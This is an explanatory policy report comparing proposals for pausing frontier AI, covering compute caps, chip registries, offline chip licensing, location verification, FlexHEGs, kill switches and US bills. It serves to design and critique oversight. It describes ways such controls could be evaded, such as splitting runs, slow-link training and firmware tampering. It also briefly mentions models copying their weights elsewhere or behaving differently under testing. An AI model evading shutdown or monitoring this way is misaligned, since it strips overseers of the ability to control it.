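| *Keep the Future Human* | Models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s |

The Pause Button's authors leave their threshold to regulators and an expert panel.

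ControlAI would license data centres with about 100 or more H100s, assuming each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second. A data centre just below that limit would need a little over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but ten working together could do so in 116 days without any of them needing a compute licence. The developer would still be breaking the law by training without a licence, but the regulator would have lost its easiest way of detecting the training.

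Aguirre would ban training above a compute limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. When the essay came out in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with that much compute. DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI's limit would have forbidden, used less than a three-hundredth of what Aguirre would allow. Companies could have continued frontier development for some time under Aguirre's caps. Aguirre intends the limit as a backstop against superintelligence, and concedes that one this high is unlikely to prevent AI that could cause serious disruption.

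Aguirre is much stricter about what counts towards the total. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, in which a large model produces the training data for a smaller one. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the smaller model's total includes the large model's training as well as its own. If a company spent 9×10^26 FLOP on a large model and 2×10^26 on a distilled copy, the copy's total would be 1.1×10^27, which exceeds the limit even though neither training run did so alone. Developers could leave out failed attempts that people had discarded. The count also stops wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the input. That phrase needs a definition, because a company could hire people to edit a large model's output and then claim that the large model's training no longer counts.

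Better methods would also weaken Aguirre's cap. Aguirre cites a trend in image recognition, where the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a run at the 10^27 FLOP limit could after five years achieve what would take almost 10^29 FLOP with today's methods. Aguirre accepts that the cap would then not be useful for very long, and would have an international agency lower it when necessary. A reader of *A Narrow Path* called the same problem that plan's primary weakness. ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI would slow some of the research behind better methods. MIRI also proposes tracking researchers, which neither ControlAI nor Aguirre does.

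### The eleven parts of the Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus on how to enforce a limit. They take most of their mechanisms from earlier MIRI work on verifying international agreements and sort them into three groups. Technical measures restrict what chips can do, traceability measures show where chips are and who is using them, and regulatory measures give governments the legal power to act.

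| Group | Mechanism | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) | Seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that checks its work |
| Technical | FLOP caps | Stop a chip or a training run at a set amount of computation |
| Technical | Offline licensing | Make a chip stop or slow down unless it receives a new licence |
| Technical | Fixed sets | Limit how many chips can work together, or how fast they exchange data |
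| Technical | Model locking | Encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on approved chips |
| Traceability | Monitoring of materials and components | Track the equipment and supplies that chip factories need |
| Traceability | Global compute supply registry | Record how many AI chips each factory makes and who buys them |
| Traceability | Know-your-customer checks | Make cloud companies verify large customers and their projects |
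| Traceability | Chain of custody | Follow each finished chip from owner to owner |
| Regulatory | Production controls | Set quotas for AI chips |
| Regulatory | Export controls | Decide which buyers abroad may have which chips, and how many |

The paper's text refers to eleven mechanisms, but its summary table lists ten. The table omits flexHEGs, which the paper describes in full later. The omission is understandable, because a flexHEG is mainly a platform for running other measures on the list, such as FLOP caps.

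Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the technical measures have limits. FlexHEGs do not exist yet and need several years of research, and the tamper-proof version of FLOP caps depends on them. Even then, a developer might get round a cap by splitting one large run into many small ones. Offline licensing could arrive within a year as an update to existing chips, but a well-resourced owner might tamper with it, and others might forge licences. Model locking would stop a thief or a customer from running a model without permission, but it would not stop the company that trained it.

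Al Ramiah and colleagues are most doubtful about fixed sets, which limit the connections between chips. Research at Google DeepMind showed that developers could train large models across scattered chips with similar results while exchanging about a hundredth as much data as before. The group concludes that limits on connections are worthwhile only alongside other controls. The DeepMind research is also a problem for MIRI's draft agreement, which relies partly on slow cables.

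Aguirre is more optimistic about hardware than Barnett and colleagues, who give restrictions through chip hardware or software their lowest grade for readiness. Under *Keep the Future Human*, chips in any high-speed cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor would by default be the company that sold the chips. Aguirre thinks today's chips already have the features for a first version, and points out that Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone. The two positions are compatible if a first version only has to work on law-abiding companies, but the difference matters a great deal if it has to withstand a government that owns the data centre.

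### One measure through the whole cycle

Al Ramiah and colleagues want governance, enforcement and verification for every mechanism. They compare these to a tax system. Governance is writing the tax code. Enforcement includes both withholding tax from wages and collecting unpaid tax. Verification is the audit, which may uncover fraud and may also show that the code needs changing, which restarts the cycle.

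The chip registry would start with a definition of a high-performance AI chip, perhaps based on its score on MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests. Manufacturers of chips that meet the definition would have to register their factories and report which chips they make, how many, and where the chips go. An international technical body would keep the records.

Governments would have to handle enforcement, since the registry would not itself block a sale. They would use its records to refuse export licences, investigate suspicious buyers and punish firms that report falsely. Penalties could include fines, loss of export privileges or exclusion from a market. A persistent offender might lose access to chip design software or the machines that make advanced chips.

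For verification, inspectors would visit factories, sometimes without warning, and compare the registry with production logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchase records. Suppose a factory's logs show 50,000 finished chips in a month, but the registry accounts for only 48,000. If the missing 2,000 are as fast as H100s and end up in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. Inspectors would have roughly that long to notice the gap, trace the buyer and get a government to act, so an annual audit would be far too slow. After such an incident, the cycle would return to governance, and the registry's managers might require weekly reports or lower the speed above which chips must be registered.

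The example also shows why the registry needs the other traceability measures. The registry records the first sale, but a chip may change owners several times afterwards. Chain of custody is supposed to cover those later transfers, but tracking them is hard because factories make millions of AI chips a year and the chips are easy to carry. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that without regular checks such a system could become symbolic. Chips sold before the registry opened would also be missing from it, and governments would have to add them using old sales records or declarations by owners.

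China is the largest omission. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that American and European agencies define the chips together with the "Chip 4" countries, which are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They also list China's absence as a weakness of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on military and dual-use technology. A registry run by the Chip 4 could still cover most advanced chips, since those countries make them, but it would record little of China's production. Chinese leaders would also probably see it as another export control, which would be a poor start for a worldwide pause.

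They are more encouraged by the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which have inspectors and near-universal membership, though they concede that both have struggled with powerful or uncooperative states. Their example for customer checks is less encouraging than they suggest. In 2024 the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for systemic failures in checking its customers. The fine shows that regulators can punish a large company, but it came after the checks had failed, and a pause could not survive many such failures.

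### Liability for the most dangerous combination

Aguirre notes that new regulation is slow (the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law) and suggests that legislators meanwhile make companies pay for the harm their most dangerous systems cause. The essay defines these as systems that combine autonomy (they can carry out long tasks without much human oversight), generality (they can do many things their developers never trained them for) and intelligence (they match human experts at what they do best).

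Normally a victim has to show that a company was at fault. Under strict liability, which courts already apply to activities such as handling explosives, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Aguirre would add joint and several liability, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any company involved, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and in the worst cases could face criminal penalties.

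Developers could avoid the stricter rules by showing that their system lacks autonomy, generality or high capability. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing, a limited personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable, and an expert chatbot may be unable to act by itself. Ordinary liability would also apply to models at or below a tenth of the compute caps and to any system whose developer can guarantee that it is safe and controllable.

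When a system combines all three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence), Keep the Future Human would eventually require government approval before training. Before release, the developer would need a safety case and a "non-removable killswitch", among other protections. The AI industry has probably built such systems already. The essay lists OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, as an example of strong intelligence, and GPT-4 as general but not autonomous. By July 2026, companies had begun to deploy autonomous "agentic" systems, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). If Congress passed Aguirre's proposed liability law now, it would probably apply to products already on sale.

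Liability is a weak way to prevent extinction because nobody would be left to sue. It can also fail in less extreme cases, if a company expects enormous profits from being first or could never pay for the damage. Aguirre hopes that personal liability for executives will make companies hold back. Aguirre would also let judges order a halt to training or use that endangers the public. These orders would be a kind of off switch, but a slow one, because somebody would first have to bring a case and persuade the court. Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale risks and wants regulators to take over once they are ready.

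### Kill switches and fire drills

ControlAI has paid more attention than the others to stopping a system quickly. Its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* is undated, but references to GPT-4 and Britain's Foundation Models Task Force suggest it was written in 2023, before *A Narrow Path*. It describes the switch as a set of procedures for quickly shutting down the development or use of a dangerous system. Each company would have a switch, and governments would have their own so that a regulator could stop several companies at once.

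ControlAI's plan might also include an international switch. If one country's leader had evidence that a model trained with a certain amount of compute was catastrophically dangerous, other leaders would receive a warning and everyone would shut down models trained with a similar amount. This could stop untested dangerous models, along with many harmless ones. It would work only if governments already knew how much compute was used to train each model, so the plan would first need something like Aguirre's accounting rules.

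ControlAI also proposes regular drills in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. It cites the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. Ten minutes a year is a small disruption for finding out whether companies would respond to a shutdown order. Such a drill would also show which hospitals or power companies cannot cope without AI. But it would mostly test whether companies can cut off their customers, not whether they could stop a model that had copied its weights to somebody else's computers, which is the harder problem.

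The later brief for Congress is less vivid and closer to something lawmakers could pass. Applicants for a training licence would have to submit a risk management plan that includes procedures for shutting down a system that becomes too dangerous. An AI Security Board within the regulator could order the shutdown of a model or application. The brief doesn't require drills, which is a weakness because a procedure that a company has never practised may not work when it is needed.

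A reader of *A Narrow Path* also pointed out that a developer and its cloud provider might hesitate to shut down a popular model because doing so would be expensive for both. The reader proposed giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator acted without good reason. That would remove the companies' financial motive for delay, but officials might also hesitate if they expected a large claim for damages.

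### What governments would do first

The plans differ most in their order of events.

| Plan | Build now | Ban now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Button | Chip registry and customer checks, at first perhaps voluntary; research on chip controls | Nothing until governments agree on a threshold | Tamper-proof hardware; binding international rules |
| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's US brief | A national regulator with licences and power to order shutdowns | Superintelligence and the three other forbidden kinds of AI | International oversight; a science of controllable AI |
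| *Keep the Future Human* | Compute accounting, chip controls and liability law | Training or running AI above the compute caps | An international agency; full licensing; whether to build controllable AGI |

In Aguirre's example, the ban comes before the means to verify it. The American government would first tell companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The order would apply to companies based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers would have to meet the first hardware requirements. Negotiations with China and other chipmaking countries would come next, followed by an international agency that receives reports directly from the chips.

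An early ban is easier to impose at a level nobody has reached, because no company has to give up an existing product. It also gives everyone a reason to build systems for checking compliance. But a competitor abroad could carry on during the year or more before checks exist. Aguirre responds that the United States could lift its pause if other countries refused to join in. That threat may persuade governments that fear an American lead to join, but it also means the first stage could collapse quickly.

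ControlAI likewise treats shutdown powers as an addition to a ban. It proposes a kill switch alongside a cap on compute, and its proposed regulator would forbid superintelligence from the start. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres and call for a prohibition on superintelligence. They argue that developers could go abroad or use existing data centres, and that restricting AI in one country alone would weaken the United States. The same objection partly applies to ControlAI's American regulator, at least until other countries adopt similar rules.

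The Pause Button comes closest to MIRI's idea of building the capacity first. Al Ramiah and colleagues write of policymakers who will one day "press" the button, and mainly ask governments and companies to start planning. They also say that voluntary measures will not be enough and that the system should make dangerous development both illegal and technically infeasible, which is closer to a permanent limit than to a button. The two would use much the same mechanisms, but a government deciding whether to sign up would want to know if it was agreeing to a ban or only to the ability to impose one.

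All three plans need far more political support than they have. The website of *Keep The Future Human* describes its measures as politically feasible, yet the chapter that explains them assumes from the start that the desire to stop is already widespread and powerful. Aguirre thinks that creating that desire would probably take either an intense public campaign or a significant disaster caused by AI. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which would put all frontier development under a single international body, but expects it to require even more political will.

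In the meantime, ControlAI is supporting the AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill on emergency shutdowns. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists it among the bill's backers. It also supplied the material for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a script for people telephoning their representatives. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu wants the bill passed in the lame-duck session, the last weeks before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. The bill would create part of the shutdown machinery ControlAI has asked for, but it bans nothing, so companies could still train the superintelligence ControlAI wants to prohibit.

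## Can the off switch be built into AI chips?

Aguirre and *The Pause Button* both call for AI chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission. The idea comes mostly from think tanks and hardware researchers, who were at first trying to deal with chip smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but has little control over a chip once it has left the country. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed building some control into the hardware.

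CNAS proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data centre chip. The module would let the chip run only if its software was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required one, it held a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. A government could withhold renewal if, for example, the owner had acquired the chip illegally or refused a legally required check.

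Much of the technology is already in use. iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a security chip to prevent cheating. But the commercial versions usually can't withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop versions that can. It also noted that governments could require the features in powerful chips without using them immediately, much as MIRI proposes building an off switch before anyone decides on a halt.

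### How a licence stops a chip

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of the idea, called offline licensing. Some existing chips, probably including Nvidia's H100, could run it after an update to their firmware, the basic software that starts and controls a chip.

The design depends on digital signatures. A regulator holds a private key, which can sign a message. Each chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. An owner who reads the key out of a chip therefore still can't forge a licence. The process has six steps:

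1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number.
2. The regulator signs a small file, the licence. It contains the identification number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The chip checks that the licence is for that chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
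4. The chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a usage counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.
6. The regulator either issues a new licence or does nothing, in which case the chip stays halted.

The chip can stay offline throughout, since the owner can use another computer to send the chip's number to the regulator. Nobody has to send a shutdown command either. A later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), explains that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Offline licensing works like a dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train when the driver lets go.

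Counting clock cycles does not show whether a chip is being used for training or inference. If a government stopped renewing all licences, a hospital's diagnostic system would shut down along with the training runs. The government could keep licensing owners who promised only to run finished models, but it would need another way to check that they kept the promise.

Owners of existing chips would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Neither method would do much about H100s already smuggled to China, because the people holding them have a strong incentive to keep the old firmware.

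### How long a cluster could keep running

Suppose a company is training a model on 100,000 H100s when its government decides on a halt. Assume that each chip runs at two billion cycles per second and performs 10^15 operations per second. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, so it would last 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. In the worst case, every chip loaded a new licence just before the regulator stopped issuing them.

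| Licences on each chip when renewal stops | Longest running time | Computation in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One new one-day licence | 1 day | 8.6×10^24 FLOP |
| One new licence of 10^15 cycles | 5.8 days | 5×10^25 FLOP |
| The same, plus one spare | 11.6 days | 10^26 FLOP |
| The same, plus nine spares | 58 days | 5×10^26 FLOP |

This cluster could perform as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's entire training in just over eight hours. Even with one-day licences, the company would have time to train almost three such models after the decision to halt. To keep the cluster below 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, each licence would have to last less than 2.8 hours.

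The cluster would usually stop sooner than the table suggests. If licences began at different times, the average chip would have about half of its current licence left, and a big training job is hard to continue while chips keep dropping out. Cutting the power would also help, since a chip in Petrie's firmware design loses the unused part of its current licence when it is switched off. Spare licences are a bigger worry, but a regulator could limit hoarding by demanding proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more.

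With very short licences, however, law-abiding companies would lose the use of their chips within hours if their link to the regulator failed. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences lasting days for this reason. A regulator would therefore have to balance the speed of a deliberate halt against protection from accidental ones.

The firmware version may not allow short licences. Petrie thinks an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits in the permanent memory best suited to recording old licences. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would allow a new licence only every 18 days over five years. The chip could instead generate a random number with each request, so that the regulator's reply works only once.

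*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, describes a RAND proposal for chips that would slow to 1% of their normal performance, rather than stop, when a licence expired. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks processor features. A single smuggled chip running at 1% would be nearly useless, but 100,000 of them would equal 1,000 chips at full speed and, if they could still work together, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 11.6 days. Slowing chips may be enough to enforce export controls, but a halt would require them to stop.

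### Making the switch hard to remove

The easiest attack on a firmware lock is to replace the firmware. Many chips already guard against this by running only firmware signed by the manufacturer and by keeping a permanent record of the oldest version allowed. A flaw in one official release could still undo the protection, because owners could install that release and never update. Physical attacks are possible too, though Petrie expects them to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

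Petrie's 2025 design is meant to make physical attacks much harder. It scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across each new chip. Every block checks its own licences, keeps its own counter and controls some simple but essential task, such as routing data. If its counter reaches zero, the task stops and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up the equivalent of 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

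The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret private project with about $1 billion and the skill to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a government that openly takes the chips apart. Such a government might have helped design or make the chips, or might know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography, so Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

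Extra blocks do not help if somebody steals the regulator's private key, because the thief could then license every chip. Destroying all copies of the key would permanently disable every chip. To reduce these risks, Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and storing backups in several places.

Ansari is wary of assuming that security features will withstand attack. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors. The H100 also has a protected mode, but Ansari notes that current versions do not work across many GPUs, which frontier training requires. Ansari therefore proposes aiming for tamper evidence instead of perfect tamper-proofing, so that inspectors could see that someone had interfered with a chip even if the chip could not prevent it. CNAS would also start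 with tamper evidence, combined with occasional inspections, and leave full tamper-proofing for later generations of chips.

That seems a sensible standard in a country whose government supports the halt, because a company caught breaking a seal would have to answer to the police. It is much weaker when the government itself breaks the seals. If inspectors could still get in, other countries would learn that the agreement had failed, but only after the chips were running.

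### Checking where a chip is

Switching off every AI chip would be far more disruptive than most supporters of a halt want. MIRI's draft agreement, for instance, would leave today's applications running. Hardware researchers have proposed several narrower controls, of which location verification is the closest to general use.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A server at a known place nearby sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen, in southern China, would take at least 17 milliseconds.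 The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Signals in real networks travel more slowly and less directly than a beam of light, so the results are approximate. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, puts the accuracy at around 50 miles. That is enough to detect most smuggling into China, but not to tell inspectors which of two data centres in the same city held the chips.

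The method also depends on the chip's secret key staying secure. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Malaysia could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticized a draft of the US bill on chip tracking for not explaining what would happen in such a case.

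Location verification works as a form of off switch only if chips shut down when they fail the location check, an arrangement known as region locking. Even then, it would not affect a dangerous training run at an approved site.

### Limiting a job or a group of chips

A cap on the FLOP a job can use directly targets training. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them weak against an attacker because they are meant for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them.

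A single chip's operation count also doesn't show how large the whole job is. In a run of 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each chip performs 10^20 operations, which takes about 28 hours. Its counter would show the same figure after 28 hours on a small job by itself. To enforce a cap on the whole run, the chips would have to identify which others were working on it and add up their totals, counting each chip exactly once.

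RAND's proposal would avoid the need to count chips by letting them exchange data at high speed only within a fixed, authorised group. One suggestion is to limit links outside the group to less than one gigabyte per second. Inference could continue, because a finished model can run on a few chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that controls on connections could also protect model weights from theft, which might give companies their own reason to want the controls.

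The Pause Button warns, though, that developers are learning to train over slow connections. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights by linking machines on different continents over the ordinary internet. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, but nobody has published a calculation of how slow connections would have to be to prevent frontier training without hindering scientific computing. The answer will change as training methods improve.

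The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) put forward in *Interim Report* as a tool for international agreements. A "guarantee processor" sealed in with the AI chip would monitor the chip's instructions and all the data going in and out. It could prove to an inspector how much computation a job had used or which data had gone into training, without revealing the model. It could also enforce operating licences. If anyone broke the seal, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

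In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect FlexHEGs to offer the greatest advantages in international governance, where each side needs evidence about the other's chips. A FlexHEG might, for example, let a data centre serve customers while blocking any training run above an agreed size. However, all the chip's traffic has to pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari found no published work on how much this would slow the chip. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early ones may have weaker security and support only simple rules.

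In the table below, "near term" means the remaining work is engineering, "needs research" means no working prototype exists, and "speculative" means there is no clear route to building the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What it could stop | What it would miss | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | All training and inference on a chip once its licences run out | Chips without the lock; it cannot block training alone | Needs research |
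| Location verification | Relocation, if combined with region locking | Training or inference at an approved site | Near term in software; needs research in tamper-resistant hardware |
| FLOP caps | Training runs above a set size | Inference below the cap; large runs disguised as several small ones | Needs research |
| Fixed sets | Training that needs fast links among many chips | Inference; training over slow links | Speculative in chips; near term as outside limits on cluster size |
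| FlexHEG | Training, inference or relocation, depending on the rules | Activity on older chips | Needs research |

The ratings are slightly higher than those of Barnett and colleagues, who gave even location tracking through chip hardware their lowest grade. Both assessments point to the same problem for a halt. The mechanism closest to general use lets governments locate chips, but those that could stop a training run from inside the chip are still mostly designs. Slower cables outside the chip, which MIRI's draft agreement relies on, are closer to ready than fixed sets inside it.

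### What chipmakers have built

Working demonstrations cover only parts of the plan. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and a startup called Mithril Security used the security module in an Intel processor to prevent unauthorised use of an AI model, according to CNAS (2024). The demonstration controlled access to one model but did not lock the chip. Transformer reports that researchers have also demonstrated location verification on H100 chips.

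Nvidia has since built its own location tool, which estimates a chip's position from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that Nvidia first offered the tool as an option for customers who wanted to monitor their equipment, and was careful to distinguish it from a kill switch.

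On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", will have to use its location-verification software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no starting date, and CSET estimates that the software can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*). The software covers 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the world's supply.

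The industry has been more sceptical in public than this suggests. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the rules, says Nvidia's representatives privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia is about to require location checks from its own customers, which makes it hard for the company to maintain that they are infeasible.

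Offline licensing is harder to ask of chipmakers, because foreign buyers may not want chips that someone else can disable. CNAS proposed that the US government promise firms easier access to export markets in return for building in the security features. Congress has been moving towards combining tracking with a sales ban, which leaves the government less to offer.

### What Congress may require

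The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, contains the tracking rules. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By early December, congressional leaders planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other two would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include the three bills.

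The committee's version of the Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would not have to be built into the chip. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would satisfy the definition, and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the department demand reports of failed checks and signs of tampering, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

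The Act would not create an off switch. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill may be read as requiring features that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause only means that the bill does not require such features, although the group says that the bill prohibits them. Chipmakers could still add operating licences voluntarily, and Congress could require them in a later law. FDD Action (2026), which also supports the bill, says that the bill would order a study of possible improvements to the security mechanisms.

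The Act would give a government planning a halt a better record of where exported chips are. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, including those at the huge New Carlisle site.

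## What would let a government order an emergency shutdown?

For the next few years, a government that wanted to stop a dangerous AI system would probably have to order the company running it to do so, because the Chip Security Act would not switch off any chips. Officials would need to hear about the danger quickly and have the legal power to act, and the company would need a working way to comply. The AI Kill Switch Act attempts to write these requirements into American law. It deals much better with products already in use than with models still in training.

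### What RAND would have governments and developers prepare

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), treats loss of control as an emergency that governments should plan for. Loss of control here means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The report's recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment.

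Detection depends mostly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little outside checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Once its weights are public, people can also modify and run it with little oversight. The RAND team wants governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to recognise one, and researchers to develop standard tests. It also recommends that governments track compute. The chip registries proposed for a halt could therefore help in an emergency, by showing officials which data centres could be running a runaway model.

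Escalation means getting news of an incident to people who can act on it. An engineer who sees a model copying files it should not touch needs to know whom to call, and that person needs to know which official to call. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks handle this differently, and that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend written protocols and regular exercises inside companies. Governments should consider making incident reports mandatory, and should give employees a protected way to raise concerns.

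Developers should prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail altogether if a system gains control of significant resources before anybody notices. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. A shutdown order can help only in the first kind of case. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing in resilience now, so that fewer systems would be vulnerable to a hostile AI.

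China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it doesn't specify which model to stop or how.

### The export law that stopped two models

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the US Department of Commerce has already had to improvise by using an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. The office calls this use of the law awkward.

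Export law is meant to control what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so it is an odd way to deal with a model that runs in an Indiana data centre and might endanger Americans. Still, the episode suggests that the government can stop a commercial model without a special statute, at least when the developer complies, which weakens the argument that officials have no power at all. But export law does not require companies to maintain a shutdown mechanism, and the next emergency may not involve anything that looks like an export.

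### Which companies the Act would cover

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to meet three conditions before the duties applied to it:

- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates such a system.
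- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

According to TechTarget, the revenue condition would probably limit the Act to major AI developers and systems builders. Some large companies might still dispute whether they qualify. For example, it is hard to say how much revenue comes from a model included in a free search engine or an office suite.

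The compute condition is set in dollars, at the market price of cloud computing in the United States. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and performs 10^15 operations per second, $100 million buys 1.8×10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the reporting limit in the 2023 executive order. If the rental price halved, the limit in FLOP would double without Congress acting.

If the price of compute halved in a year and better training methods cut the compute needed to a third, a developer could match today's $100 million model for about $17 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this, because the Act calls for new definitions within 90 days and every year after that. When writing them, the Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the system's usefulness for cyberattacks and weapons, and how the developer makes its weights available.

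### What a company would have to be able to do

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect computer networks. Within 90 days of the Act becoming law, they would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- Stop inference on the system.
- End users' access to it.
- Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk.
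- Shut the system down.

The Act does not define "shut down". The rules would have to specify whether it means stopping every running copy, disconnecting the copies in storage or something else. They would also have to set a time limit, since a mechanism that takes three days to work could otherwise satisfy the Act. The Act does not require drills, although RAND and ControlAI recommend practising.

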